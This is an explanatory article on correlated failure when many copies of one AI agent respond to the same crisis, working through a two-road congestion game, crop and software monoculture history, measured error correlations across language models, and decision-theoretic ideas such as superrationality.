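# Correlated failure when millions of identical AI agents respond to one crisis

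## Many copies of one agent facing one shortage

Correlated failure among AI agents is harm that arises because many agents act or err together rather than independently. The worry is greatest in emergencies, when too many people need the same roads, servers or buyers at once. If a large share of those people rely on copies of the same AI system, the copies may read the same news, reach the same conclusion and overwhelm the option they all picked.

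Suppose a town has two roads out and a wildfire is burning a few miles away. At ten past four, the county sends one alert to every phone. Most households have an AI agent that reads the alert, checks the map, chooses a route and guides the car. The valley road is empty and a little shorter than the hill road, so every agent chooses it. By half past four, most of the town's cars are stopped on the valley road and the hill road has hardly any traffic. No agent misread the alert, and each would have given its family the best advice available if it had been the only agent in town.

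An agent here is an AI system that chooses and acts for a user. Each running copy counts as one agent, so 4,000 households with the same app have 4,000 agents. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A policy can be deterministic, always producing the same action from the same input, or it can include a random draw. The population is everyone whose choices affect one another, which includes the 4,000 agents and any neighbours driving on their own judgement. A common signal is information that reaches all or most agents in the same form at about the same time, such as the county's alert. Each road's capacity is how much traffic it can carry per unit of time before service worsens.

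Something close to this happened in Los Angeles in December 2017. The Skirball Fire had closed the 405 freeway in the Sepulveda Pass, and officials said that some drivers looking for a way round had followed navigation apps into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. The police cautioned people against using apps like Google Maps and Waze to get out of a fire zone (LAist, 2017). A city councilman's motion also blamed the apps for congestion where officials were ordering streets closed, as reported in *Waze, Google Maps make traffic matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires* (Orange County Register, 2017). The case differs from the imagined town, where the agents have good data and still jam the road. LAist noted that the apps' data do not always reflect threats on the ground, and a route into a fire is bad advice even for a single driver.

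Besides roads, AI devices compete for resources such as charging slots, relay bandwidth and traffic priority, according to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). In its model, each device must decide at each step whether to try for a resource without knowing the resource's capacity or the number of rival devices. A household agent at ten past four is in roughly the same position. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with other organisations' agents, describes the same pattern among energy-trading agents that share reservoirs and power lines. Each agent draws what its own task requires, which is rational for its firm, but together they draw more than the reservoir or line can sustain.

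### The two-road game

Real towns are too messy to calculate with. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested groups of language-model agents on a much simpler case: two identical roads, and a group of travellers who all choose at the same moment. A road's travel time, in minutes, is

20 + 80 × (share of travellers using it)

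The trip takes 20 minutes on an empty road and 100 minutes when all 50 travellers use it. Each extra car adds 1.6 minutes to everyone's trip on that road, so travel time rises steadily from the first car onward, with no sharp limit at which traffic seizes up.

Call the share on road A *p*. Then a fraction *p* of the travellers take 20 + 80*p* minutes and the remaining 1 − *p* take 20 + 80(1 − *p*). Weighting each time by the fraction who experience it gives an average of

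*p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 20 + 80[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

The bracket equals 1/2 + 2(*p* − 1/2)², so the average simplifies to

60 + 160(*p* − 1/2)²

With an equal split, *p* is 1/2, the second term vanishes and the average is 60 minutes. With everyone on one road, *p* is 0 or 1, the second term is 160 × 1/4 = 40, and the average is 100. Because the imbalance enters as a square, small departures from an equal split cost almost nothing and large ones cost a great deal. For 50 travellers the figures are these:

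| Split | Busier road (min) | Quieter road (min) | Average (min) | Time for one driver who leaves the busier road alone (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 : 25 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 61.6 |
| 30 : 20 | 68 | 52 | 61.6 | 53.6 |
| 40 : 10 | 84 | 36 | 74.4 | 37.6 |
| 47 : 3 | 95.2 | 24.8 | 91.0 | 26.4 |
| 50 : 0 | 100 | empty | 100 | 21.6 |

(At 25 : 25 neither road is busier, and the last column gives the time of anyone who changes roads.)

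In the 47 : 3 row, the crowded road carries 47 of the 50 travellers, so it takes 20 + 80 × 0.94 = 95.2 minutes. If one of those 47 drivers switched roads and nobody else did, the quiet road would carry four cars and take 20 + 80 × 0.08 = 26.4 minutes. That driver would save 68.8 minutes.

Game theorists call this a congestion game, in which an option gets worse for each user as more users choose it. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium when no one could do better by changing only their own choice. The equal split is a Nash equilibrium, unlike the split of 47 to 3, because a driver who switched roads would become the twenty-sixth car on the other road and take 61.6 minutes instead of 60. It is the only equilibrium split for 50 travellers. Even at 26 to 24, a driver on the busier road could cut their time from 61.6 minutes to 60 by switching.

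So the best outcome for the group is also one that nobody has a reason to leave. The economist Robert Rosenthal, who began the study of congestion games in 1973, proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium in which each player picks an option without randomising. But knowing that an equilibrium exists is not enough for the players to coordinate on one. There are about 126 trillion ways to put 25 of 50 named drivers on road A and the rest on road B. All are equally good, and a driver cannot work out from the rules of the game which one the others have in mind.

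*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* classes the overdrawn reservoir as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more at everyone else's expense. The traffic jam is different because a driver who leaves the crowded road saves over an hour and also saves 1.6 minutes for each of the 46 drivers left behind, though the move adds 1.6 minutes for each of the three already on the quiet road. If drivers made selfish choices one at a time, the jam would clear.

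The difficulty is that identical drivers may not switch one at a time. Suppose all 47 drivers on the crowded road run the same deterministic policy, have the same information and correctly calculate that a driver who switched alone would take 26.4 minutes. All 47 switch, joining the three already on the other road, and all 50 take 100 minutes. Each driver's calculation assumed that everyone else would stay on their current road, but everyone else was making the same calculation.

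The same 50 agents can remain exact copies of one another and still divide between the roads if each flips its own coin, taking road A on heads and road B on tails. Some mornings the split will be 28 to 22 or more uneven, and across many mornings the squared gap between *p* and 1/2 averages 1/(4 × 50), or 0.005. Multiplying this by 160 gives an expected delay of 0.8 minutes, for an average trip of 60.8 minutes. In general, the expected delay is 40 minutes divided by the number of travellers, which is two minutes for 20 travellers and a few thousandths of a second for a million. Random choice therefore works best in the large populations that cause the worry.

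Identical agents can therefore produce almost any result between the best and the worst in the table, depending on how their shared policy responds to a shared message. Ezaki and colleagues describe the worrying possibility that agents built from one model may interpret a message alike and so link decisions that would otherwise be separate.

The game leaves out most of what makes a fire frightening. Its roads are equally long and equally safe, and a wrong choice only delays a traveller by minutes. Travellers can also choose again the next day knowing the previous day's times, while a household in a fire evacuates only once. But each choice in the game still depends on all the others, and the game is simple enough to check by hand.

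### Where the worry came from

Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike. The word comes from farming, where it refers to growing one crop, often one variety of it, over a large area. The most famous disaster of farming monoculture is the Irish potato famine of 1845–49. Schneier (2010) writes in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that Ireland had planted a single variety, and the genetically identical plants succumbed to the same rot.

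In 1970, southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 16% of the US corn crop. Most of the hybrid seed planted that year carried a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which seed companies had adopted to avoid the expense of removing tassels by hand. A new race of the fungus was exceptionally virulent on plants with that trait. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* treats the epidemic as an unusual and unlucky consequence of a sensible technical advance, and notes that public researchers resolved the problem within a year. It disputes the account, often given in textbooks, that breeders did not understand the danger of uniformity. The paper's reading is arguably more worrying for AI agents, because it implies that uniformity can lead to widespread failure even when no one has been foolish.

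The blight prompted a 1972 report on the genetic vulnerability of major crops. Nearly two decades later, the National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* corrected the idea that uniformity by itself makes a crop vulnerable. The danger comes when plants over a large area are uniform in the particular trait that a pest or drought acts on. The American chestnut was genetically varied, but a fungus virtually destroyed it because the trees shared a susceptibility to it. The National Academies describe such cases as unusual.

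After the Morris worm spread across the early internet, observers pointed out in 1989 that it could infect only a few types of machine. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) concluded more generally in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* that once someone finds a way into one computer, every computer with the same configuration is open to the same attack. They proposed making copies differ in ways that would not matter to users. They altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, so that each compilation added a random amount of padding to the program's memory layout. This disrupted a simple attack on a Linux printing program.

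Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) turned the argument into a public quarrel with *CyberInsecurity*, which criticized Microsoft. They cited one estimate that put Windows' market share above 97%. They argued that worms such as Slammer had spread quickly because the next machine was so predictable. Backups protect against random faults, they wrote, but "having more computers with the same vulnerabilities cannot help" against an attack that reaches all of them.

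Schneier, one of that report's seven authors, took back much of its argument in a 2010 essay. He pointed out that computers running the same operating system still sit behind different firewalls and have different patches and settings. The virulent Storm worm reached between one and ten million of its more than one billion possible victims. Diversity also costs money and requires expertise, and one system secured by experts can be safer than two maintained by amateurs. A choice between two or three products also offers far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties in South America. "In monoculture terms, two is little better than one," he wrote. These objections all apply to AI agents in some form. Copies of one model serve users with different instructions and histories, and few companies can build a leading model.

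The most recent work extends the concern from shared software to shared judgement. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied employers or lenders who rely on the same algorithm to screen applicants. They described the familiar fear of "correlated failures" in conditions the algorithm handles badly, then proved that sharing an accurate algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even without a shock.

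That last result resembles the example of the town with two roads. In the cases of the corn and the worms, the copies shared a flaw that something from outside exploited. The valley road can jam without an attacker or a flaw in any single agent. All it takes is a road with limited capacity and a great many agents that give the same good answer. In a game with two roads and 50 drivers, 47 drivers switched at once, which showed that individually sensible responses can be disastrous together. How far this applies to real evacuations, working AI agents and markets is an empirical question.

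It is harder to say whether it matters that the agents are identical. Fifty identical agents that each choose between two roads by flipping a coin will usually split almost evenly. People who share no software cause traffic jams every day, and agents from rival companies, different in nearly every respect, could still read the same alert and all choose the shorter road, much as one fungus killed genetically varied chestnut trees.

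## What it means for agents to fail together, and how to measure it

Many AI agents can fail together because they share an error, because they depend on one provider that breaks down, or because they crowd into the same option. These causes are different, though people often discuss them as a single problem.

A shared error occurs when many agents are wrong about the same thing. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven model families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

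In a shared outage, agents stop working at the same time because a service they all rely on fails. McNeal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors* that a fault at Anthropic on 13 November 2026 disrupted the Claude chatbot, its coding tool, its connectors to other services and the interface that other software uses to reach the model. A separate Microsoft outage had already caused most requests to Claude's Microsoft 365 connector to fail, so an agent can also lose a service because its provider's supplier is down.

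Crowding, as on the valley road, can happen without a mistake or a breakdown, because choices that are each defensible can together exceed capacity. It is the main subject from here on. Crowding depends heavily on timing, unlike a shared error such as that of Kohli's judges, which would have been just as wrong if their answers had been spread over ten minutes. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), 400 simulated trading agents that reacted to one headline on a common schedule crashed the market in every run under all but one of the settings. When each agent traded on its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%.

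One kind of failure can also cause another. If a provider goes down during a fire and every agent that relied on it switches to the same backup service, the outage causes crowding at the backup.

### From a shared policy to correlated actions

Copies of one agent share a policy but can act differently, as the coin-flipping drivers did. The effect on the road depends on how closely their actions are correlated.

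Here *r* is the correlation between two agents' choices over many crises. If each agent is equally likely to take road A or road B, two agents choose the same road with probability (1 + *r*)/2. At *r* = 0 they match half the time, as two coin flips would, and at *r* = 1 they always match.

To find out what *r* does to traffic, score an agent 1 if it takes road A and 0 if it takes road B. At even odds, each score has a variance of 1/4, and any two agents' scores have a covariance of *r*/4. The total for *N* agents therefore has a variance of *N*/4 from the agents taken singly, plus *N*(*N* − 1)*r*/4 from the links between them. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of *p*, the share of the population on road A:

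Var(*p*) = (1/4)[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

The term divided by *N* shrinks as the population grows, because independent choices cancel out, but the standalone *r* term does not. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for trading agents and calls the *r* term a floor, because adding agents cannot bring the variance below it.

Another way to express the same fact is to ask how many fully independent choosers would vary as much as the actual population. A group of *M* independent choosers has a variance of 1/(4*M*). Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for *M* gives the effective number of independent decisions:

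*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from survey research. The statistician Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to calculate how much information a pollster loses by interviewing people who resemble one another. The errors of Guneet Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. As the population grows, the effective number levels off near 1/*r*. Using this limit, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Saurabh Kohli, 2026) estimates that AI agents managing the savings of any number of clients amount to about two independent decision-makers.

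The two-road game converts this variance into minutes. The average trip takes 60 + 160(*p* − 1/2)² minutes, and the expected value of the squared gap is Var(*p*), so the expected delay beyond 60 minutes is

40[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

For a million agents, the figures are these:

| Correlation *r* | Chance that two agents match | Standard deviation of the number on road A | Effective number of independent decisions | Expected delay beyond 60 minutes |
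|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 50.005% | 5,000 | 9,900 | 0.24 seconds |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 50,000 | 100 | 24 seconds |
| 0.1 | 55% | 158,000 | 10 | 4 minutes |
| 0.5 | 75% | 354,000 | 2 | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 100% | 500,000 | 1 | 40 minutes |

At *r* = 0 the formula gives the coin-flippers' delay, which keeps shrinking as the population grows. With any positive correlation, the delay never falls below 40*r* minutes.

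A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice by watching two agents, because they would make the same choice 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. In a population of a million, it raises the standard deviation from 500 cars to 50,000, as if 100 people each independently chose where to send 10,000 cars.

How much 50,000 cars matter depends on the road. In the game they add 24 seconds on average, because travel time rises gently with traffic. Suppose instead that each road could carry 525,000 cars and that traffic stopped above that number. If the choices were independent, the split would have to be 50 standard deviations from even to reach the limit, which will never happen. At *r* = 0.01, the limit is only half a standard deviation from an even split.

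### What a single correlation leaves out

Agents' choices can be correlated even when each agent chooses at random on its own. Suppose the wording of an alert shifts every agent's odds equally, so that in half of all crises each agent takes road A with probability 0.55 and in the other half with probability 0.45. The agents choose independently once the alert is out, but across crises their choices are correlated because each alert shifts them all toward the same road. If *q* is the probability of choosing road A after a given alert, then *r* is four times the variance of *q*, so here *r* = 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. With a million agents, about 550,000 cars end up on one of the roads in every crisis.

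Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found this pattern in an extreme form. They put 529 estimation questions to 15 models and collected 2.5 million answers, many from each model on every question. On a given question, copies of a model varied independently around the model's average answer, with a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03 in their deviations from that average. But the average was often far from the truth, and all the copies shared its error. Across all questions, the errors of two copies had a correlation of about 0.91, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Combining 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

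Agents can also crowd onto one road when the correlation between their choices is low. Suppose the valley road always looks a little better and every agent takes it with probability 0.9, in every crisis, using its own independent draw. Once the 0.9 is known, seeing one agent's choice doesn't help predict another's, so *r* is zero. Yet about 900,000 of a million cars take the valley road every time, and in the two-road game the average trip would last 85.6 minutes. The formula for the delay assumed even odds. In general, the expected delay is 160 times the sum of the variance of *p* and the squared distance between its average and 1/2. A steady preference that all agents share affects only the distance, so predicting crowding requires measuring the average split as well as the correlation.

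Two populations with the same *r* can have very different worst crises. The alert that tilts every agent by five percentage points causes a delay of about 24 seconds in every crisis. Agents in another population might choose independently in 99 crises out of 100 and all take the same road in the hundredth, with either road equally likely. Their correlation is again 0.01 and their average delay is again 24 seconds, but that average comes from one 40-minute jam and 99 crises with almost no delay.

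Language models show some sign of this lopsidedness. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models missed 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems that every model missed. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about applying a correlation measured on ordinary days to an emergency.

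### Common causes and influence

Agents may act alike because they share a cause or because they copy one another. Shared causes include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the standing instructions that a company gives every copy, and inputs such as the county's alert. These causes require no contact between agents, so the alert at ten past four could lead 4,000 agents to choose the valley road before any car had left its driveway. Copying takes longer because agents first have to see what others are doing.

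De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia designed the experiment in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) to isolate the agents' influence on one another. They had agents choose between the letters "k" and "z", so there was no reason to prefer either option, and started each group evenly split. At each step, they picked one agent at random, gave it a list of the other agents and their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and were not told to agree.

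Models are often biased toward one label over another, and that shared bias could have produced agreement even if the agents had no influence on each other. De Marzo and colleagues therefore swapped the two labels at random throughout each run, so that a bias toward "k" would not consistently favour either side.

In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs. Agents running the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For nearly all of the ten models, one curve described the chance that an agent would pick an option:

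*P*(*m*) = (1/2)[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here *m* is the option's lead, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At *β* = 0, an agent ignores the group and picks at random. At *β* = 1, a small lead stays roughly the same: if 60% of the group supports an option, the next agent picks it with a probability of about 60%. Above *β* = 1, a small lead grows. At *β* = 3.75, a value that matched how quickly groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents reached agreement, the next agent joins a 60% majority with a probability of about 82%. Physicists use the same equation for a magnet in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others.

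Larger groups need a stronger majority force, *β*, to reach complete agreement in a reasonable time. The required *β* is about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues put the largest group that could readily agree at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required *β* at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. Among these models, which date from 2023 and 2024, the more capable ones generally conformed in larger groups.

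Following the majority would be the wrong habit in a two-road evacuation, but the experiment did not test that situation. Its agents had no other information to go on, and neither letter became worse as more of them chose it, so joining the majority was harmless. An evacuating agent that knows the valley road is filling up has a reason to avoid it. A follow-up paper, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), reported that conformity can lead a group to a bad outcome even if its members are well aligned individually.

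When agents keep their shared preferences, a larger group can become more predictable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations of agents that settled on one word from a pair in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. According to City St George's, the London university where Flint works, the outcome became effectively certain as populations grew, for every model and word pair tested. Some combinations needed only two agents, while others needed around ten thousand. Individual preferences did not always predict the result. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when asked alone, but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". Testing a single agent may therefore mislead researchers about which option a large group of its copies will choose.

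### How alike different models are

Agents from rival companies may make the same mistakes even though they share neither weights nor standing instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests for this in more than 350 models. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so the paper looks at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly and counts how often they picked the same wrong answer.

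On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong answers to each question, two models that both answered wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they matched 42% of the time, against 12.7% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

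Ross and colleagues found a similar link with capability when they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed each model's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, and sharing a provider made no significant difference.

Random guessing is a low baseline, however, because some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer and others are hard for almost everyone. Two students who have never met will often both miss the hardest question on an exam.

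Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, compared 395 models on 27,842 questions. A measure of agreement beyond chance had a median of 0.498 before any adjustment for question difficulty. Zinner then adjusted for difficulty with an item-response model, a tool from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. After this adjustment, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was −0.018. On this evidence, most of the agreement came from questions that are hard for nearly all models.

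That result has important limits. The two medians, 0.498 and −0.018, come from different measures, so they are not on the same scale. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models, about 4%, had enough answers in common to qualify. When Zinner put 1,500 new questions to a new panel of ten models, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families. The public release also doesn't include enough data to reproduce every analysis. In a separate stress test, a severe conflict in the models' instructions made joint failures about 4.3 times as common. A confusing official order in a real emergency might resemble that test more than the average exam question.

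*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) had already reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. Adjusting for question difficulty shrank the correlations and turned some slightly negative. But a correlation near zero can be misleading, because researchers usually have to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost disappeared, because any question they all missed counted as hard. The correlation came back as models from other companies were added. The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can make any pattern of agreement look like independent behaviour.

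To measure difficulty separately from the models' own errors, Guneet Kohli sorted the sentence pairs by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed about them. If the judges had kept the same error rates at each level of difficulty but voted independently, their majority vote should have been about 94% accurate. The actual panel's was 72% accurate. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or about 14% when the pairs were sorted more finely. This evidence favours real dependence between models, although a question that people find easy may still be hard for every language model.

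*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports how often copies of a single model failed together in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where three copies tried to read the same teammate. With Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Some cases were hard for every copy, and this shared difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. It therefore accounted for most of the association, but not all.

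Reducing the correlation between models' errors may not prevent many joint errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to label claims true or false from the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Two models that are often wrong will sometimes be wrong together by chance, so accuracy matters as well as correlation.

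When the harm comes from crowding, the total correlation and the average split are the measurements that matter. A road carries the same number of cars whether drivers chose it because their agents share weights or because it was the obvious choice, so subtracting the correlation due to the problem's difficulty would undercount the traffic. The adjusted figure is useful for the narrower purpose of predicting whether moving some households to another company's agent would help. If the agents agree because of the problem itself, a different model will probably make the same choice.

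Studies of shared errors also leave out the questions that both models answer correctly, but correct answers can cause crowding too. If each agent has a 95% chance of correctly identifying the shorter of two roads and drives down the one it picks, about 95% of the cars will be on the shorter road, even if the agents' mistakes are independent.

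## How sensible individual choices can add up to disaster

On most days a crowded road is only a nuisance. The case for expecting disaster when many AI agents face the same crisis rests on five premises:

1. An option gets worse as more agents take it.
2. A common signal reaches the agents at about the same time.
3. The agents turn that signal into the same action.
4. They act before they can see the combined result and correct it.
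5. The option's capacity cannot absorb them in the time that the crisis allows.

All five premises can hold for people with radios. They could hold more often with AI agents, because an agent can act on an alert within seconds and copies of one model may respond in the same way.

### Taking the premises away one at a time

This kind of disaster requires congestion. Suppose the county's alert tells households to shut their windows against smoke, and 4,000 agents do so at once. Each family's windows work just as well when the neighbours' are closed too. The agents can't crowd one another, though they would still share any error in the advice.

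Agents can reach the same conclusion from separate evidence, even without a common signal. When Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT agents no public report about the roads, nearly every agent still changed roads each morning, because everyone on the busy road had just had the same slow trip. A public alert is still the easiest way to bring many agents to the same conclusion at once. If households heard about the fire at different times, departures would spread out and later drivers might see the traffic.

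If the agents receive the same alert but act differently, the jam goes away, as it did for the coin-flippers. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) see the danger in agents reasoning in similar, deterministic ways about the same recent history, which tends to make them move together. Disaster only requires more agents to choose an option than it can serve, even if others choose differently.

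Agents can have more or less opportunity to see and correct the combined result of their choices. Suppose the 50 drivers leave one by one, each sees an up-to-date count of cars on both roads, and each takes the emptier road, or road A if the counts are equal. The first driver takes A, the second takes B, and the group splits 25 to 25, even though everyone follows the same deterministic policy. If the count updates only after every tenth car, the first ten drivers all see two empty roads and take A, the next ten take B, and the final split is 30 to 20, for an average trip of 61.6 minutes. With an update after every fortieth car, the split is 40 to 10 and the average is 74.4 minutes. With no update, all 50 drivers take road A and spend 100 minutes on it. The harm depends on how many agents commit themselves before the next update, and copies that all choose within seconds of an alert are like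 the drivers who get no update.

Time and capacity separate a delay from a disaster. Say that 4,000 cars need to leave the town and that each of its two roads can carry 1,000 cars an hour:

| Time before the fire arrives | Cars that escape if drivers use both roads equally | Cars that escape if all use the valley road | Cars left behind because of crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
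| 2 hours | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 hours | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

With four hours' notice, crowding only delays people. With one hour's notice, half the town fails to get out however well the agents divide drivers between the two roads. Crowding does the most damage at two hours, when the roads can just clear the town if drivers use both of them fully. So not every bad outcome in a fast fire is due to the agents' similarity, and a slow emergency in which the same agents did no harm doesn't show that they are safe.

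### Three meanings of "sensible"

People who say that each agent chose sensibly may be using different standards, and in the case of the two roads, those standards lead to different choices.

A choice can be sensible in the sense that it would be the best one if nobody else changed what they were doing. The 47 drivers who jammed the quiet road by all switching to it at once had each made a sensible choice in this sense.

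A more careful agent forecasts what the others will do. It expects them all to take the quiet road, so it calculates that it could have the busy road to itself and finish in 21.6 minutes. If all 50 agents make that forecast, they all take the busy road and the trip lasts 100 minutes. Thinking further ahead doesn't help. An agent that foresees this second jam should take the quiet road, but if it expects the others to foresee the jam too, it should take the busy road again. Its choice depends only on whether it stops after an odd or an even number of steps of reasoning.

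Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, contrasts a congestion game with a guessing game in which players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Each further step of reasoning lowers the best guess until it reaches zero and stops. A congestion game has no such stopping point. The effect also appeared among Ezaki and colleagues' agents, about 96% of whom ended up on one road after a warning that other drivers might switch.

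People avoid this problem partly because they respond to the same situation in different ways. In route-choice experiments that Kets describes, some players changed roads after a slow trip, while others stayed because they expected everyone else to change. Each response makes sense only when enough people choose the other one.

One forecast can stay correct even if every driver believes it, namely that the other 49 will each flip a fair coin to choose a road. On average, 24.5 of them will then be on each road, and the driver making the forecast will add one more car to whichever road it picks. Since it can expect 25.5 cars and a trip of 60.8 minutes either way, the forecast gives it no reason to prefer one road. If every copy of the agent breaks the tie by taking the road listed first on the map, they all end up on that road.

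The remaining standard is to choose the best rule for every copy to follow. Suppose all 50 agents take road A with probability *x*, each using its own independent draw. The share on road A then has a variance of *x*(1 − *x*)/50, and the average trip in minutes is

60.8 + 156.8(*x* − 1/2)²

The average is lowest when *x* is 1/2, so the best shared rule is for each copy to flip a fair coin. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, reach the same answer for two players who score only when they choose differently. If both players follow the same fixed choice, they never score.

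An agent loses nothing by following the coin here, as long as everyone else follows it too. In other situations, which shared rule is best depends on what people want from it. Mori and Johnson consider three agents that compete for one unit of a resource. If each agent tries for it with probability 1/3, average demand equals supply, but two or more agents try at once and overload the resource 25.9% of the time. A probability of 1/2 maximizes the number of agents that choose well, including those that stay away from an overload, but it raises the rate of overload to 50%. A power company and its customers might disagree about which rule is best.

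### An agent that knows it is a copy

A capable agent might notice that it is one of many copies and immediately adopt the shared rule. If so, the disaster would seem to require agents that can forecast traffic but don't realize that they and their copies are part of it.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, made the classic case for reasoning about everyone at once. He sent 20 friends a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each friend chose once, to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the others do, yet each player earns $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect.

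Hofstadter argued that if reason alone determines the answer, equally rational people in the same position must all reach it, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and everyone does better if all cooperate. He called a group superrational if its members reason this way and rely on one another to do so. To his disappointment, 14 of the 20 friends defected.

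On the two roads, arriving at the same answer causes the jam. Hofstadter described this kind of problem too, in what he called the Platonia dilemma. Twenty people may each send a telegram, and the sender wins a billion dollars if exactly one telegram arrives. If everyone sends one, or nobody does, nobody wins. The best shared rule is for each person to roll a 20-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen number, which gives about a 38% chance of a single telegram.

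This rule takes more willpower to follow than the coin flip for choosing between the two roads, because a driver gains nothing by ignoring the coin. A player whose die comes up wrong knows there is a 38% chance that nobody else is sending a telegram, so sending one anyway is worth hundreds of millions of dollars on average.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a related idea into a general theory of choice. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a rational agent asks "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" In causal decision theory, one of the two standard alternatives, the agent asks which of its own physical acts would cause the best outcome. The two approaches differ when agents are copies of each other. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that copies running the same procedure on the same problem must produce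 the same output, a link that the causal analysis omits. On the two roads, their shared output can be the instruction to flip a coin, and the coins can still land differently.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) objects to the theory because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would find out what would happen if every instance of its procedure behaved differently. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), which deals with choices by duplicated agents, acknowledges that a causal theorist could reject the idea of linked decisions, but replies that any agent would want to prescribe linked decisions to others, including its own future copies. This dispute matters less in the two-road game than in the prisoner's dilemma, because even a causal theorist has no objection to flipping the coin if everyone else is flipping one.

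The harder problem is what the agents need to know. Hofstadter's players must be rational, rely on the others to be rational, rely on the others to rely on everyone else, and so on without end. In Tohmé and Viglizzo's formal version, each player must be certain that all the others are of the same type and will follow the same best rule. The game must also look the same from every player's position and have only one best shared rule, because players with two equally good rules might pick different ones.

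A household agent in a fire would have much less information than that. It may not be able to tell how many nearby cars are following copies of itself. The agents' situations also differ, since one family lives beside the valley road and another is towing a horse trailer.

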